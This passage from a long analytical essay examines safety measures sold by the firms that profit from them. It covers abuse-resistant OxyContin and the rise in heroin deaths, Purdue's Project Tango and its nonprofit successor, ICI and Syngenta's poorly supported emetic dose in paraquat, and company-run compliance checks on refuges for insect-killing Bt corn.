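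Eighty-eight patients had misused both the original and the abuse-resistant versions of OxyContin. Of these, 38 switched from snorting or injecting to swallowing, which is a gain because injecting carries a risk of HIV and hepatitis as well as overdose. Another 30 found ways around the new design, and the remaining 20 had always swallowed the tablets.

The survey has no comparison group, so it can't separate the new tablet's effect from the effects of other changes after 2010. It also measures OxyContin misuse as a share of everyone entering treatment for opioid addiction. If more heroin users entered treatment, that share would fall even if the number of OxyContin misusers stayed the same. But a national household survey found that OxyContin misuse fell about 40% between 2010 and 2014, so most of the drop was probably real. Cicero and Ellis say their data can't show whether the new tablet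 kept people who swallowed pills from starting to inject, which could be its most important benefit. Their funding came partly from subscriptions paid by fourteen drug companies, though the funders had no role in the analysis.

### The shift to heroin

Heroin deaths in the United States were fairly flat until 2010 and then more than tripled in four years. The new OxyContin was an obvious possible cause, but so were a national crackdown on careless prescribing, cheaper heroin and the after-effects of the recession. Two groups of economists tried to separate their effects.

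Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states. Purdue changed the tablet everywhere at once, but the change should have mattered most where the most people had been misusing the old one. Before 2010, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Heroin death rates in states with high and low misuse were almost identical and moved in parallel until the change, then diverged. Each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. The 0.89-point gap between Illinois and Rhode Island would mean about 2.2 extra deaths per 100,000, compared with a national heroin death rate of 1.0 in 2010.

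States with a lot of OxyContin misuse also had other drug problems, and other policies to deal with them, which might explain their rise in heroin deaths. Alpert and colleagues found that earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise once they accounted for OxyContin misuse. The link between OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths barely changed when they controlled for prescription-monitoring laws. It also held when they left out Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia, the states most affected by the closing of Florida's "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone. Heroin prices did not fall faster in the states with high OxyContin misuse, and cocaine deaths did not show the same pattern as heroin deaths.

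By one estimate, the new tablet caused as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That figure is less certain than the comparison of states it is based on, because it requires estimating what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked instead at when heroin deaths began to change. They tested each month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point, fitting one curve to the heroin death rate before it and another to the rate after it. The best fit was September 2010, the month after Purdue switched tablets. The amount of oxycodone that doctors prescribed to a large group of insured patients stopped rising in August. None of the seven other opioids the paper checked showed a significant downturn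 in that quarter, which counts against a general change in prescribing.

Timing alone can't rule out the effect of another event in the same month, so the researchers also sorted states by how much oxycodone they had received and how much heroin was already available, judged by earlier heroin deaths. Heroin deaths rose fastest where both were high, and combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall in those states. In states with plenty of oxycodone but little heroin, combined deaths grew more slowly after the tablet changed, so the new version may have saved lives there. This is probably the most useful finding in either paper because it suggests that the same defence can help or fail depending on what else is sold nearby.

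Florida's crackdown could also explain part of the rise in heroin deaths. Evans and colleagues found that these deaths grew about 4.5-fold by the end of 2014 in the states that had relied on Florida's clinics, and 3.5-fold in the rest. They conclude that the crackdown, most of which took effect only in the second half of 2011, could explain at most a quarter of the rise in the first group. Others have pointed out that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but that rise does not explain the sudden change in 2010.

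Evans and colleagues state in their abstract that a heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death, but their evidence for exact cancellation is weaker. They found no statistically clear break in the combined national total of heroin and opioid deaths, which doesn't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Alpert and colleagues also had trouble measuring the net effect, because deaths from other opioids were already rising faster in the high-misuse states before 2010. Still, both studies make it hard to believe that the new tablet greatly reduced overdose deaths in its first few years.

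Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin. At those rates, if ten people stop misusing pills and three of them take up heroin, the expected number of deaths is unchanged. Among the patients Cicero and Ellis questioned, 56 had either quit or switched drugs, and at least 26 of those switched to heroin. People in treatment are much more seriously addicted than the average misuser, so the share among everyone who gave up OxyContin must be lower, but a share of 30% would be enough to cancel out the deaths prevented.

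In the long run, a tablet that is hard to crush might have kept new people from becoming addicted, and total deaths would have fallen as existing users recovered or died. Evans and colleagues thought this might prevent only about 120 deaths a year. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found instead that over a longer period the change stimulated illegal drug markets to grow and evolve. By then the illegal supply included fentanyl, an opioid about fifty times as strong as heroin. *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, a summary of their work from NBER, an American economics research institute, reports that overall overdose rates rose in the places where people had misused OxyContin.

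### A defence tested against one product

In September 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers to judge the new tablet after ten years on the market. Most thought it had reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin, but most did not think the evidence showed that it had reduced overdoses.

Purdue designed the tablet to resist tampering, and it does. But it can do that without reducing deaths, which is what the public needed. Whether deaths fall depends on what people do after finding that they can't crush the tablet. If the tablet is judged by OxyContin misuse, someone who switches to heroin counts as a success.

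Research on these tablets often measures only abuse of the drug itself. *Do abuse deterrent opioid formulations work?* (Dart, Iwanicki and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of whether such a product reduced "overall abuse of the drug in the community". That is a sensible question about a drug, but abuse of it could fall sharply while total deaths rose. In Canada, where officials considered making abuse-deterrent versions compulsory, most opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting tablets meant for swallowing, according to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*. Even a tablet that was impossible to snort or inject would not have prevented those deaths.

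Independent researchers did eventually find the problem. Economists could use death records, surveys and drug shipment data without Purdue's permission, so outsiders could check the abuse-resistant pill's effects far more easily than doctors could check Boehringer's data on dabigatran. But the two heroin studies were not published until 2018 and 2019, and heroin deaths had been climbing for two and a half years when the FDA ruled in Purdue's favour. The ruling did not depend on the total number of deaths, so Purdue kept its protection from generic copies of the old tablet whether or not the new one saved lives.

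This doesn't mean the FDA should have allowed the old tablet back on the market in 2013. People who had moved to heroin might not have moved back, and a cheap, crushable version could have drawn in new users. The mistake was treating a harder tablet as an answer to addiction, when the people already addicted still needed treatment. Alpert and colleagues argue that treating addiction may be more effective because it reduces demand for every opioid at once.

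### Project Tango

Purdue also considered selling treatment. The Massachusetts attorney general sued the company in 2018, and the full complaint, made public in early 2019, describes an internal plan called Project Tango. In 2014 and 2015, according to the complaint, Purdue staff and members of the Sackler family, who owned the company, studied a venture to sell buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to relieve craving and withdrawal. Planning documents described addiction treatment as an attractive market, and pain treatment and addiction as naturally linked. One showed a funnel leading from pain treatment to addiction. In 2016 the family considered selling Narcan, a nasal spray that reverses overdoses. Neither plan went ahead.

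Purdue responded to the lawsuit by saying that the attorney general had picked selectively from millions of company documents to make Purdue look bad. A complaint is one side's case, and companies study many deals they never make. Buprenorphine and Narcan work, other companies already sold them, and too few people with addictions were getting treatment.

The fifth question in the first section was whether defence sales grow with the danger. The answer is reassuring for the crush-resistant tablet, because less misuse meant fewer tablets sold, and Purdue went ahead anyway because keeping out generics was worth more. The objection to Tango is that its sales would have grown with addiction. A company selling both OxyContin and buprenorphine would have earned money when a patient became addicted and again when the patient sought help. Even if the treatment was good, the company would have had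 less reason to prevent addiction.

### Purdue's successor

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits. It ceased to exist on 1 May 2026, and a new company, Knoa Pharma, took over its business. The settlement is worth about $7.4 billion, of which the Sacklers are to pay about $6.5 billion over fifteen years. *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by the law firm Davis Polk, puts the share for individual victims at up to $865 million. Most of the rest goes to states and local governments. Critics quoted in BINJ's *Just Say Knoa* said the settlement shut out too many victims' families.

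A nonprofit foundation owns Knoa, Purdue's successor, which has no obligation to maximise profits. Purdue Pharma (2025) said that its successor would provide "millions of doses" of addiction treatments and overdose-reversal medicines at no profit. By the time of the handover, the promise was to sell them at or below the cost of making them, according to 1stOncology's *Purdue Pharma dissolves in bankruptcy, names board of nonprofit successor* (2026). In late 2026 Knoa is seven months old, and its supply of these medicines is still mainly a commitment.

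Selling at or below cost removes the motive that made Tango troubling, because Knoa gains nothing from an extra overdose. It also removes the profit motive to supply more, and each dose sold below cost loses money. The volume will therefore depend on the foundation and the officials who oversee the settlement.

Knoa also still makes OxyContin, though it is not allowed to promote opioids. Hartford Business Journal's *Purdue Pharma dissolved as $7.4B opioid settlement takes effect* reports that the company's revenue will help pay for overdose medicines and addiction treatment. Part of the money for these will therefore come from selling opioids, and if doctors prescribe less OxyContin, as many public health officials would like, Knoa will have less to spend on them.

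## The vomiting agent added to the weedkiller paraquat

Purdue had laboratory tests of its new tablet before regulators kept generic copies of the old one off the market. In the 1970s the British chemical company ICI sought a similar advantage for its paraquat weedkiller, Gramoxone, with much weaker evidence. It added PP796, a drug that causes vomiting, in the hope that anyone who swallowed Gramoxone would vomit it up in time to survive. ICI's pesticide business later became Syngenta, a Chinese-owned company based in Switzerland.

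Gramoxone contains paraquat, which ICI first sold in 1962. Paraquat disrupts photosynthesis in plants, and the leaves fill with highly reactive molecules that destroy their cells. It does similar damage in people, where the reactive molecules attack the fats, proteins and DNA of cells, according to the Australian pesticide regulator's *Paraquat Final Review Technical Report* (APVMA, 2026). The lungs and kidneys are damaged most, and the lungs can scar until the person can no longer breathe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns in *Paraquat Dichloride* that even a small accidental swallow can be fatal and that there is no antidote.

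Since doctors cannot reverse the damage, a defence has to keep paraquat out of the blood. PP796 is poorly suited to this because it causes vomiting by stimulating the brain. The gut has to absorb it first, and absorbs paraquat in the meantime. In 1968 the head of ICI's toxicology laboratory wrote that drugs of this kind were unsuitable for Gramoxone because they took at least half an hour to act. In 1971 P. F. C. Bayliss, who wrote up ICI's human research on PP796, warned that the drug had no clearly defined vomiting dose. He added that when people did vomit, it was usually after 15 minutes, by which time they would probably have absorbed a toxic amount of paraquat.

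The letters and memos behind this history became public through an American lawsuit by farmers who blamed paraquat for their Parkinson's disease. *The Paraquat Papers*, an investigation by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye and the news outlet Unearthed, gives the fullest account of them. Lawyers and campaigners chose which documents to highlight, so the selection probably shows ICI at its worst, but ICI's own staff wrote the documents.

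### How ICI chose the dose

Deaths from paraquat in Britain had risen every year since the start of the 1970s. Some victims had drunk it by mistake from a soft drink bottle, and others had swallowed it on impulse in a moment of distress. In 1973 Roy Goulding, who ran the National Poisons Information Service, told ICI executives that he believed most people who attempt suicide do not really want to die, and pleaded with them to act quickly. ICI faced a larger commercial threat in the United States, where the EPA published rules in 1975 under which it could review a pesticide for a possible ban if there was no emergency treatment for poisoning.

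In January 1976 ICI asked one of its toxicologists, Michael Rose, to look into adding an emetic, a drug that causes vomiting, to paraquat. A company memo advised him to choose an established emetic if possible, because a new compound would need extensive toxicology tests. Rose's working party considered three well-known emetics and PP796, and picked PP796 at its first meeting. ICI already had safety data on PP796 from testing it as an asthma drug, a use it had abandoned because the compound made volunteers dizzy and sick.

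Rose recommended a concentration of 0.05%, or half a gram per litre. He estimated that this would make most people vomit within an hour if they swallowed the smallest amount of Gramoxone that ICI thought could kill. Experiments on dogs, pigs and monkeys suggested that a far higher dose was needed. Rose explained the gap by arguing that people were more sensitive to PP796 than animals.

His evidence for this was thin. In the main trial, ICI had given the drug to only 12 volunteers. Two vomited, one of the two people on the second-highest dose and the only person on the highest. The latter did not vomit for two hours, much too late to help anyone who had swallowed paraquat. Rose left out two volunteers on a middle dose who had not vomited. At a lower dose, he added 34 people from a separate study, four of whom had vomited. In the resulting figures, the share who vomited rose smoothly with the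 dose, from none to 11%, 50% and 100%. But the 100% was based on one person, and that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

R. Cavalli, a toxicologist at Chevron Chemical, which sold ICI's paraquat in the United States, spotted the problem within months. ICI had told Chevron that its chosen dose of the vomiting agent would probably make 80% of people vomit within 15 minutes. Cavalli found nobody in the trial results who had vomited that fast. He asked Rose why ICI didn't give some volunteers the proposed dose in water, which would have exposed nobody to paraquat. Rose admitted that the human data was "certainly weak" but said a volunteer study was not feasible for ethical reasons.

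Rose then lowered the estimate to 70% of people vomiting within an hour, and finally to "the majority." Even so, Chevron told the EPA in April 1977 that human trials, supported by animal data, had shown what dose would make most people vomit.

### Keeping paraquat on sale and rivals out

In October 1976, ICI's directors received a plan to introduce the emetic worldwide. Its aims were to persuade regulators that the new Gramoxone was a major advance against poisoning and to get them to allow no other kind of paraquat. Because ICI held the patent on the emetic mixture, competitors would then be unable to sell their own paraquat.

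ICI largely achieved both aims. In 1977 Western Samoa proposed banning paraquat because of a rise in self-poisoning, but dropped the proposal when ICI promised that all future shipments would contain the emetic PP796. By 1981 ICI staff reported that requirements to add an emetic had given Gramoxone "an effectively exclusive position" in Britain, France, Australia, New Zealand, Venezuela and most of the Japanese market. They thought the emetic had probably prevented bans in France and Venezuela.

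In the same secret memo, from August 1981, ICI staff were much more pessimistic about whether the emetic worked. The company had been following poisonings in Britain and Japan, and the staff wrote that PP796 did make people vomit but that "no statistical evidence has emerged" of fewer deaths. They believed it had at best saved a few people who had swallowed small amounts. They feared that regulators might ask for proof that it saved lives and ban paraquat if ICI had none. They also doubted that ICI could still argue for making the emetic compulsory.

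The EPA approved PP796 the following spring. It then decided not to open the review that ICI had feared, partly because it expected rapid vomiting to reduce the amount of paraquat absorbed. Other countries later required an emetic.

In the first section's inequality, G is the extra profit from a defence that works, and here it was close to zero. The emetic made ICI a great deal of money, but regulators asked whether Gramoxone contained it, not whether fewer people died, so an effective dose would have earned no more than an ineffective one. The people at risk were mostly farming families, including children, and many of them had no part in choosing the product. ICI was also unlikely to be found out while it collected most of the evidence on poisonings and did not have to publish it.

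### Heylings's memo and the cost of something better

In January 1990 the toxicologist Jon Heylings sent his manager a memo, *Emetic Concentration in Paraquat Formulations*, that challenged the 0.05% figure (Heylings, 1990). ICI had hired him four years earlier to work on safer forms of paraquat. He had noticed that the experimental mixtures all contained much more emetic than Gramoxone did, and had gone back to Rose's data to find out why.

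Heylings concluded that the dose of PP796 was "probably well below" an effective dose for people. Dogs, pigs and monkeys all needed about the same dose per kilogram of body weight, and there was no physiological reason to expect the brain's vomiting centre to respond differently in people. He recommended ten times as much PP796 in standard Gramoxone and argued that this would reduce deaths, especially from accidents. ICI had already doubled the emetic in Weedol, its paraquat granules for British gardeners, in 1985.

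Heylings's manager, Lewis Smith, partly agreed. Smith had himself recommended a fivefold increase in 1985, and later in 1990 he and Heylings advised that animals had to vomit within 20 minutes to survive a lethal dose. But Smith declined to investigate how Rose had reached his figure, putting it down to "some misunderstanding or confusion".

Cost was one obstacle. A manager in the herbicide business estimated that using five times as much emetic would raise the emetic's cost from 1.5 to 7 pence per litre of weedkiller. ICI was then selling enough paraquat for roughly 70 million litres of Gramoxone a year, so the extra emetic would have cost about £4 million, or 2% of paraquat's annual sales of around £200 million. The company would also have needed a new plant to make PP796. K, the cost of real protection, was therefore moderate, but even a moderate K can decide the matter when G is near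 zero.

Other defences would probably have saved more lives but cost much more. ICI's unpublished survey of British poisonings in the early 1980s found that 78% of people poisoned with Gramoxone died, compared with 16% of those poisoned with products like Weedol, whose granules contained far less paraquat, came in small sachets and were hard to swallow in quantity or by mistake. ICI also accepted that heavily diluting Gramoxone could measurably improve survival. In 1987 its planners wrote that introducing heavy dilution or granules everywhere would "destroy group profit from paraquat". They kept the safer versions in reserve for countries that threatened a ban.

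The emetic therefore did harm beyond failing to save lives, because ICI and its regulators could point to it while the most dangerous version stayed on sale. A better emetic might have been used the same way. Heylings listed an eventual return to stronger concentrates among the benefits of his proposal, and Syngenta later hoped that a safer formula would let it sell full-strength paraquat again in France, Germany and Japan.

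### An emetic in the international standard

The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) publishes specifications that describe what a pesticide of acceptable quality contains. National regulators copy them, although they are not laws. In the 1990s the FAO began to require an emetic in paraquat that would make at least half of those who swallowed it vomit in about half an hour. Syngenta says it asked for this requirement itself.

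In the mid-1990s ICI's successor, Zeneca, also wanted the European Union to make PP796 compulsory. Heylings objected in detail to a draft report for the EU that relied on Rose's analysis, but the version Zeneca submitted still cited Rose. In 2003 the EU approved paraquat again and required liquid products to contain an effective emetic, taking account of the FAO specification.

That year Syngenta also persuaded the FAO to name PP796 as the only compound known to qualify. Manufacturers had to add at least 0.23% of the paraquat's weight, roughly the ratio ICI had used since the 1970s. FAO's *Paraquat Dichloride* (2003) has an appendix on measuring the amount of PP796 in a product. A laboratory could use this method to check whether a rival had added the required amount of the emetic, but not whether that amount was enough to save anyone.

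A patent from the 1970s would have expired by 2003, but a specification like this can still hold back competitors. A rival has to find a supplier of PP796, add it and prove to each regulator that it has done so, while Syngenta already had the product and the paperwork. Australia's regulator adopted the FAO's requirement in 2013 and reported in 2026 that 12 of the country's 18 approved sources of paraquat had not been shown to meet the revised standard, which also limits impurities. Eleven of the 12 belonged to companies other than Syngenta.

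In May 2003, when the German company Bayer showed interest in adding the emetic PP796 to an insecticide, a Syngenta manager warned colleagues that this might bring more scrutiny of the amount in Gramoxone.

The barrier did not last, and more than 750 companies now have registrations to sell paraquat. In California, Gramoxone accounted for only about half the paraquat products applied between 2017 and 2021, according to EWG's *Syngenta exits paraquat production, but other manufacturers will continue supplying it* (2026).

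### What happened to people who swallowed it

ICI first looked for evidence from real poisonings in Western Samoa, where it had introduced the emetic early, partly to show that it worked. By 1980 it had given up there because it found the data too hard to collect, and the few results it had gave no sign that the emetic reduced the risk of death. It then funded a survey in Britain between 1980 and 1982, which also produced the comparison of Gramoxone and Weedol. Two poisons specialists, Meredith and Vale, published some of the results in 1987. They reported that 65% of people who had swallowed paraquat containing the emetic vomited within 30 minutes, compared with 55% of those who had swallowed less. But most of the people in the survey who had taken paraquat with the emetic had swallowed Weedol or a similar granular product, which contained more emetic relative to its paraquat. Meredith and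 Vale did not separate the products, so their figures cannot show how well the emetic worked in Gramoxone. The ICI scientist overseeing the survey told colleagues in 1982 that there was very little evidence of any effect on deaths.

Doctors in ten Sri Lankan hospitals later collected much better data. *Dose ingested, vomiting, and outcome in patients ingesting a standard paraquat 20SL* (2022) covers 441 people who had swallowed standard paraquat liquid between 2003 and 2008. Of these, 68.5% vomited within 30 minutes, well above the FAO's threshold. More than half vomited that quickly even among those who had swallowed the least. PP796 was probably the cause, because paraquat without it took one to two hours to induce vomiting in animal tests.

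Heylings had predicted that the dose would be too low to make people vomit after a minimal lethal amount. The patient data mostly contradicted this, but 74% of patients whose outcome was known died. Among patients who vomited within 30 minutes, 81.7% died, compared with 54.4% of those who did not. Early vomiters had generally swallowed more, but their risk of death was still about double after the researchers adjusted for the reported amount, age, treatment and other factors.

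Vomiting did not necessarily cause these deaths. The researchers suggest that early vomiting was a sign of heavier exposure, which fits the higher paraquat levels in those patients' blood. The study also cannot rule out some benefit from the emetic, because everyone in it had swallowed a product containing PP796, so there was no comparison group. Still, if the emetic had been saving many lives, it is hard to see why people who vomited early fared worse at every level of exposure. Syngenta helped fund the research, and one researcher was a consultant to the company, so any bias would more likely have favoured the emetic.

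It is less clear whether a larger dose would have worked. Of the patients who vomited early and whose intake was known, nearly three quarters vomited within 15 minutes, inside the 20-minute window that Heylings and Smith identified in animals. If the patients remembered the timing correctly, vomiting quickly was not enough on its own. A larger dose made dogs vomit more forcefully, and it might still help people in the same way. Michael Eddleston, a toxicologist at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed the published and unpublished evidence in 2022 and suggested that the dose of PP796 might be too low to be effective.

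Syngenta had tested a new paraquat mixture called Inteon in Sri Lanka from 2004. It contained an alginate that forms a gel in the stomach, a laxative to move the paraquat through the gut, and three times as much PP796 as the standard product. Three months after poisoning, 36.7% of the people who had swallowed Inteon were alive, compared with 27.1% of those who had swallowed the standard product.

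The gain was meaningful for a product this dangerous, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the emetic, because the other two ingredients changed at the same time. Survival also rose over the study years among people who had swallowed the old product, from about 23% to 31%. That rise may have been due to chance, but it could also mean that better hospital care accounted for part of Inteon's advantage.

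In September 2006 Syngenta used the Sri Lankan results to ask the EPA to cancel its older American formulation, and opposed letting rivals sell versions of it. New tests on dogs then showed a smaller benefit than the company had expected. Syngenta ended the project in early 2008. One of its managers later wrote that the benefit was considerably less than the tenfold improvement the company had "repeatedly claimed".

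Sri Lanka had meanwhile made manufacturers dilute paraquat from 20% to 6.5%. Eddleston says that the death rate among people poisoned with it fell from 65% to 20% in that period. Other things may have changed too, but the drop is several times larger than the one seen with Inteon and is consistent with what ICI's planners in 1987 expected dilution to do. The country began phasing paraquat out in 2008 and banned it in 2014.

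### Syngenta's reply

Heylings, who had left Syngenta in 2007, raised the matter again in 2018 after finding that the FAO still specified the old ratio. He accused Rose, who has since died, of fabricating the case for the dose. Syngenta met Heylings several times, had a statistician reanalyse the trials and rejected the accusation in 2019. Its head of regulatory affairs told him there was no evidence of fabrication, Rose had no conceivable motive for it, and ICI had added the emetic voluntarily to improve survival.

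Syngenta also argued that Rose's report no longer mattered because later studies of real poisonings had superseded it. In a briefing titled *Jon Heylings*, Syngenta staff used Meredith and Vale's figures to argue that Gramoxone met the FAO specification. They wrote that, as far as they knew, no regulator had ever asked for more PP796. They also credited the company with other protections, including a blue-green dye, a warning smell, clearer labels, training and sealed systems for transferring the liquid. They cited a survey in which Britain's last recorded poisoning from drinking paraquat by mistake was in 1992.

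In its 2021 public statement, Syngenta also argued on medical grounds against using more emetic. Paraquat is corrosive, so vomiting exposes the throat to it again, and drowsy patients may inhale their vomit. Continued vomiting can also stop doctors from giving activated charcoal, which binds paraquat in the gut. The company cited a review by Jeff Brent, a toxicologist at the University of Colorado, who saw no added clinical benefit in a higher dose. Brent said that a change would need a human trial, and that there was too little data to justify one. Syngenta said that it and its predecessors had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in safer products, and that their only motive in setting the dose had been to find the most appropriate level.

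Syngenta is right that the standard product makes most people who swallow it vomit within half an hour, although the figures it relied on in 2019 came mostly from granules and proper evidence was not available until 2022. The 1976 data could not justify the dose of emetic, as Heylings argues, and Syngenta's own statistician found the trials "incapable of supporting a confident conclusion" about how much to add. By 1981 ICI knew it had no good evidence that the emetic saved lives, but it went on promoting it to regulators.

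It is not settled whether Rose deliberately distorted the data. His letters to Chevron show that he knew the evidence was weak, which is different from inventing it. But it is hard to accept the claim that he had no conceivable motive, because ICI was facing possible bans and hoped the emetic would shut out competitors.

The medical argument against a stronger emetic is also weaker than it appears. If inducing vomiting does more harm than good, that counts against any dose, yet Syngenta told its staff that removing the emetic, PP796, would be unacceptable. It also kept the higher level from Inteon in its American Gramoxone, at about 2.7 times the FAO minimum, while selling the original concentration in countries such as India. In the Sri Lankan study, charcoal and similar treatments did not improve survival, so losing the chance to give them may do little harm. Eddleston also points out that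 no side effect is worse than death, so a stronger emetic would be riskier only if it killed more people, which he thinks very unlikely. Brent is still right that only a trial could show a benefit, and nobody has run one.

### Regulators and the end of Syngenta's production

Regulators that still allow paraquat now put more effort into keeping people from swallowing it at all. The EPA restricts it to certified applicators and requires closed packaging to prevent people from pouring the liquid into other containers. It attributes one or two deaths a year in the United States to people drinking paraquat that someone had illegally poured into a drinks bottle. Its public guidance on preventing such deaths does not mention the emetic. In November 2025 the agency said it would require manufacturers to supply new data on whether paraquat evaporates from treated fields and reaches bystanders.

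In June 2026 Australia's pesticide regulator, the APVMA, decided to keep paraquat but to permit fewer uses, require more protective equipment and ban spraying from backpacks. Most of its concern was for birds and mammals that feed in treated fields. It did not find convincing evidence that approved uses cause Parkinson's disease. Its standard still lists PP796 as the only compound that meets the requirement for a vomiting agent, although the FAO has dropped that statement from its latest specification. Suppliers that have not shown compliance must submit test results from five batches.

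About 70 countries have banned paraquat, according to Food Manufacturing's *Syngenta Ending Production of Herbicide Banned in 70 Countries Linked to Parkinson's*. Britain is one of them, but Syngenta went on making it there for export. On 3 March 2026 Syngenta announced that it would stop all production by the end of June and close the paraquat operation at Huddersfield, its only plant for the chemical (Syngenta, 2026). It blamed competition from generic producers and said that paraquat made up less than 1% of its sales. In the 1980s paraquat had supplied 30% of the profits of ICI's pesticide business.

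Others suspect that lawsuits contributed to Syngenta's decision to stop making paraquat. More than 5,000 people have joined the American federal litigation over Parkinson's disease, and legislators in at least twelve states have introduced bills to ban or restrict paraquat, according to Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *Facing lawsuits and public outrage, Syngenta will no longer manufacture paraquat*. The lawsuits concern long-term exposure, not swallowing, so the largest legal cost Syngenta faces over paraquat does not depend on whether the vomiting agent worked.

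In *Syngenta to Stop Production of Gramoxone®*, Robertson and Ball (2026) told American farmers that Syngenta plans to stop selling Gramoxone when its stocks run out or on 31 December 2026, whichever comes first. Other manufacturers will keep supplying paraquat, and will still have to add an emetic where regulators follow the FAO specification.

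## Insect-killing crops and the rules that slow insect resistance

Syngenta, which inherited ICI's paraquat business, also sells corn that makes its own insecticide. The insecticide comes from a bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), whose proteins kill certain insects by attacking the lining of the gut. People have sprayed Bt on crops and forests for more than eighty years because it does little or no harm to humans and most other animals. In the 1990s seed companies began putting the genes for these proteins into corn and cotton, so that a caterpillar swallows the toxin when it bites the plant. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik 2025) reports that Bt varieties covered 86% of American corn land in 2024.

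The hazard is resistance, a pest's inherited ability to survive a poison that used to kill it. A Bt plant makes its toxin all season in most of its tissues, and some of the pests eat almost nothing but that crop. The few insects that can survive the toxin then leave most of the offspring. If resistance spreads, farmers who paid for the seed lose its protection, and some will go back to harsher insecticides. Bt sprays may also stop working for organic growers, who never bought the seed.

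The countermeasure is a refuge, an area where the farmer plants an ordinary variety and lets the insects live.

### How a refuge slows resistance

An insect carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose that one version of a gene, r, protects a larva from the toxin only if both of its copies are r, and that one in every thousand copies in the population is r. The chance that a larva has two r copies is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. About 2,000 larvae in a million have one r copy, and they die on the crop, as do larvae with none.

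If all 100 million larvae in a district feed on Bt corn, 100 survive. They have only each other to mate with, so all their offspring inherit two copies of the resistance allele r. The toxin stops working in that district after one generation, although the pest needs longer to rebuild its numbers.

If a fifth of the corn is refuge, 80 million larvae feed on Bt corn and 80 of them survive. The other 20 million survive in the refuge (leaving aside deaths from other causes), and only about 40,000 of those carry r. A resistant moth from the Bt corn therefore has a 99.8% chance of mating with a moth that has no copy. Each of their offspring gets one copy and dies if it feeds on Bt corn. The share of r in the population rises from 0.001 to 0.001004 in one generation. With a 20% refuge, r takes about 250 generations to reach one half, compared with about 50 for a 5% refuge.

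This works only if the toxin kills larvae with a single copy of the resistance gene r, so the plant has to make a lot of it. *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (Gassmann, 2021) defines a high dose as 25 times the amount needed to kill a susceptible insect, or enough to kill 99.99% of them. If one in ten single-copy larvae survives, the toxin stays effective for about 16 generations instead of 250, even with the 20% refuge. The gene must also be rare. If r starts at 5% of copies instead of 0.1%, a high dose stays effective for about eight generations. If both conditions fail, the toxin stays effective for about five. Resistant insects must also meet refuge insects before they mate.

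Companies can lower the odds of resistance with a pyramid, a plant that makes two toxins against the same pest. If surviving each toxin requires two copies of a different rare gene, only one larva in a trillion survives both. Regulators therefore accept smaller refuges for pyramids. But once insects resist one of the toxins, the plant is in effect a single-toxin crop, and its refuge is too small.

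### The companies as inspectors

The EPA regulates Bt crops as pesticides and requires every company that sells them to carry out a plan for slowing resistance. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* sets out the terms. For corn with one toxin against moths, the refuge of non-Bt corn must be 20% in the Midwest and 50% in cotton-growing regions, where the same pest is exposed to similar toxins in both crops. The refuge must be within half a mile of the Bt field. For pyramids, which have two or more toxins against the same pest, the figures are 5% and 20%.

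The companies have to teach farmers these rules, survey them anonymously, visit farms and report to the EPA every year. The EPA oversees the scheme but leaves the checking to the companies. A farmer who breaks the rules gets a warning letter and another visit the next year, and one who breaks them two years in a row can lose access to that company's Bt seed for a season. Outsiders who want a full report have to file a freedom of information request.

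The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, obtained the reports for 2005 to 2008. Jaffe (2009), in *Complacency on the Farm*, its analysis of them, found that more than 90% of farmers had followed the rules in the surveys up to 2005. By 2008 the results were much worse:

| Corn growers following the rules, 2008 | Corn for moth pests | Corn for rootworm | Corn for both |
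|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: refuge big enough | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Survey: refuge close enough | 88% | 63% | 66% |
| Company visits: both rules met | 86% | 85% | 86% |

The visits mostly produced higher figures than the survey, although they should have produced lower ones because a farm had to meet both rules to pass. Company staff or seed dealers were inspecting their own customers, and the companies did not publish how they chose the farms.

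The companies said they could not rule out that part of the apparent decline in compliance came from moving the survey from the telephone to the internet in 2007. But the visits also showed a decline, from 96% in 2006 to 86% in 2008 for corn that targets moths, so some of it was probably real. If the telephone survey overstated compliance, compliance was already poor before 2007.

Jaffe estimated that farmers broke the rules on 13 million acres in 2008, about 15% of all American corn. That overstates how much refuge was missing. The figure matches the whole Bt corn area multiplied by the share of farmers out of compliance, so it includes farms whose refuge was only slightly too small or too far away. Still, the companies themselves classed most of the violations their visitors found as significant.

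Between 2003 and 2007 the visitors recorded 541 significant violations, and the companies cut off three farmers. The companies told the EPA that all the others had corrected their violations by the following year. They may have, but the companies were judging their own success, and they kept the definition of "significant" secret so that farmers would not commit violations that fell just short of it. A company that cuts off a farmer also loses a customer, probably to a rival.

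Jaffe wanted independent inspectors, discounts on refuge seed and fines for companies whose customers ignored the rules. The industry's trade body, BIO (2009), replied that the programme was one of the most successful of its kind. From 2011 the companies directed more visits at farmers whose purchase records showed too little refuge seed, according to Ag Proud's *Report shows increased refuge compliance in 2012*. This was a sensible use of records only the companies had, but the inspectors still worked for them. Governments can also inspect farms. In Portugal the authorities checked ten farms growing Bt corn in 2024 and found full compliance, according to EFSA's *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report*.

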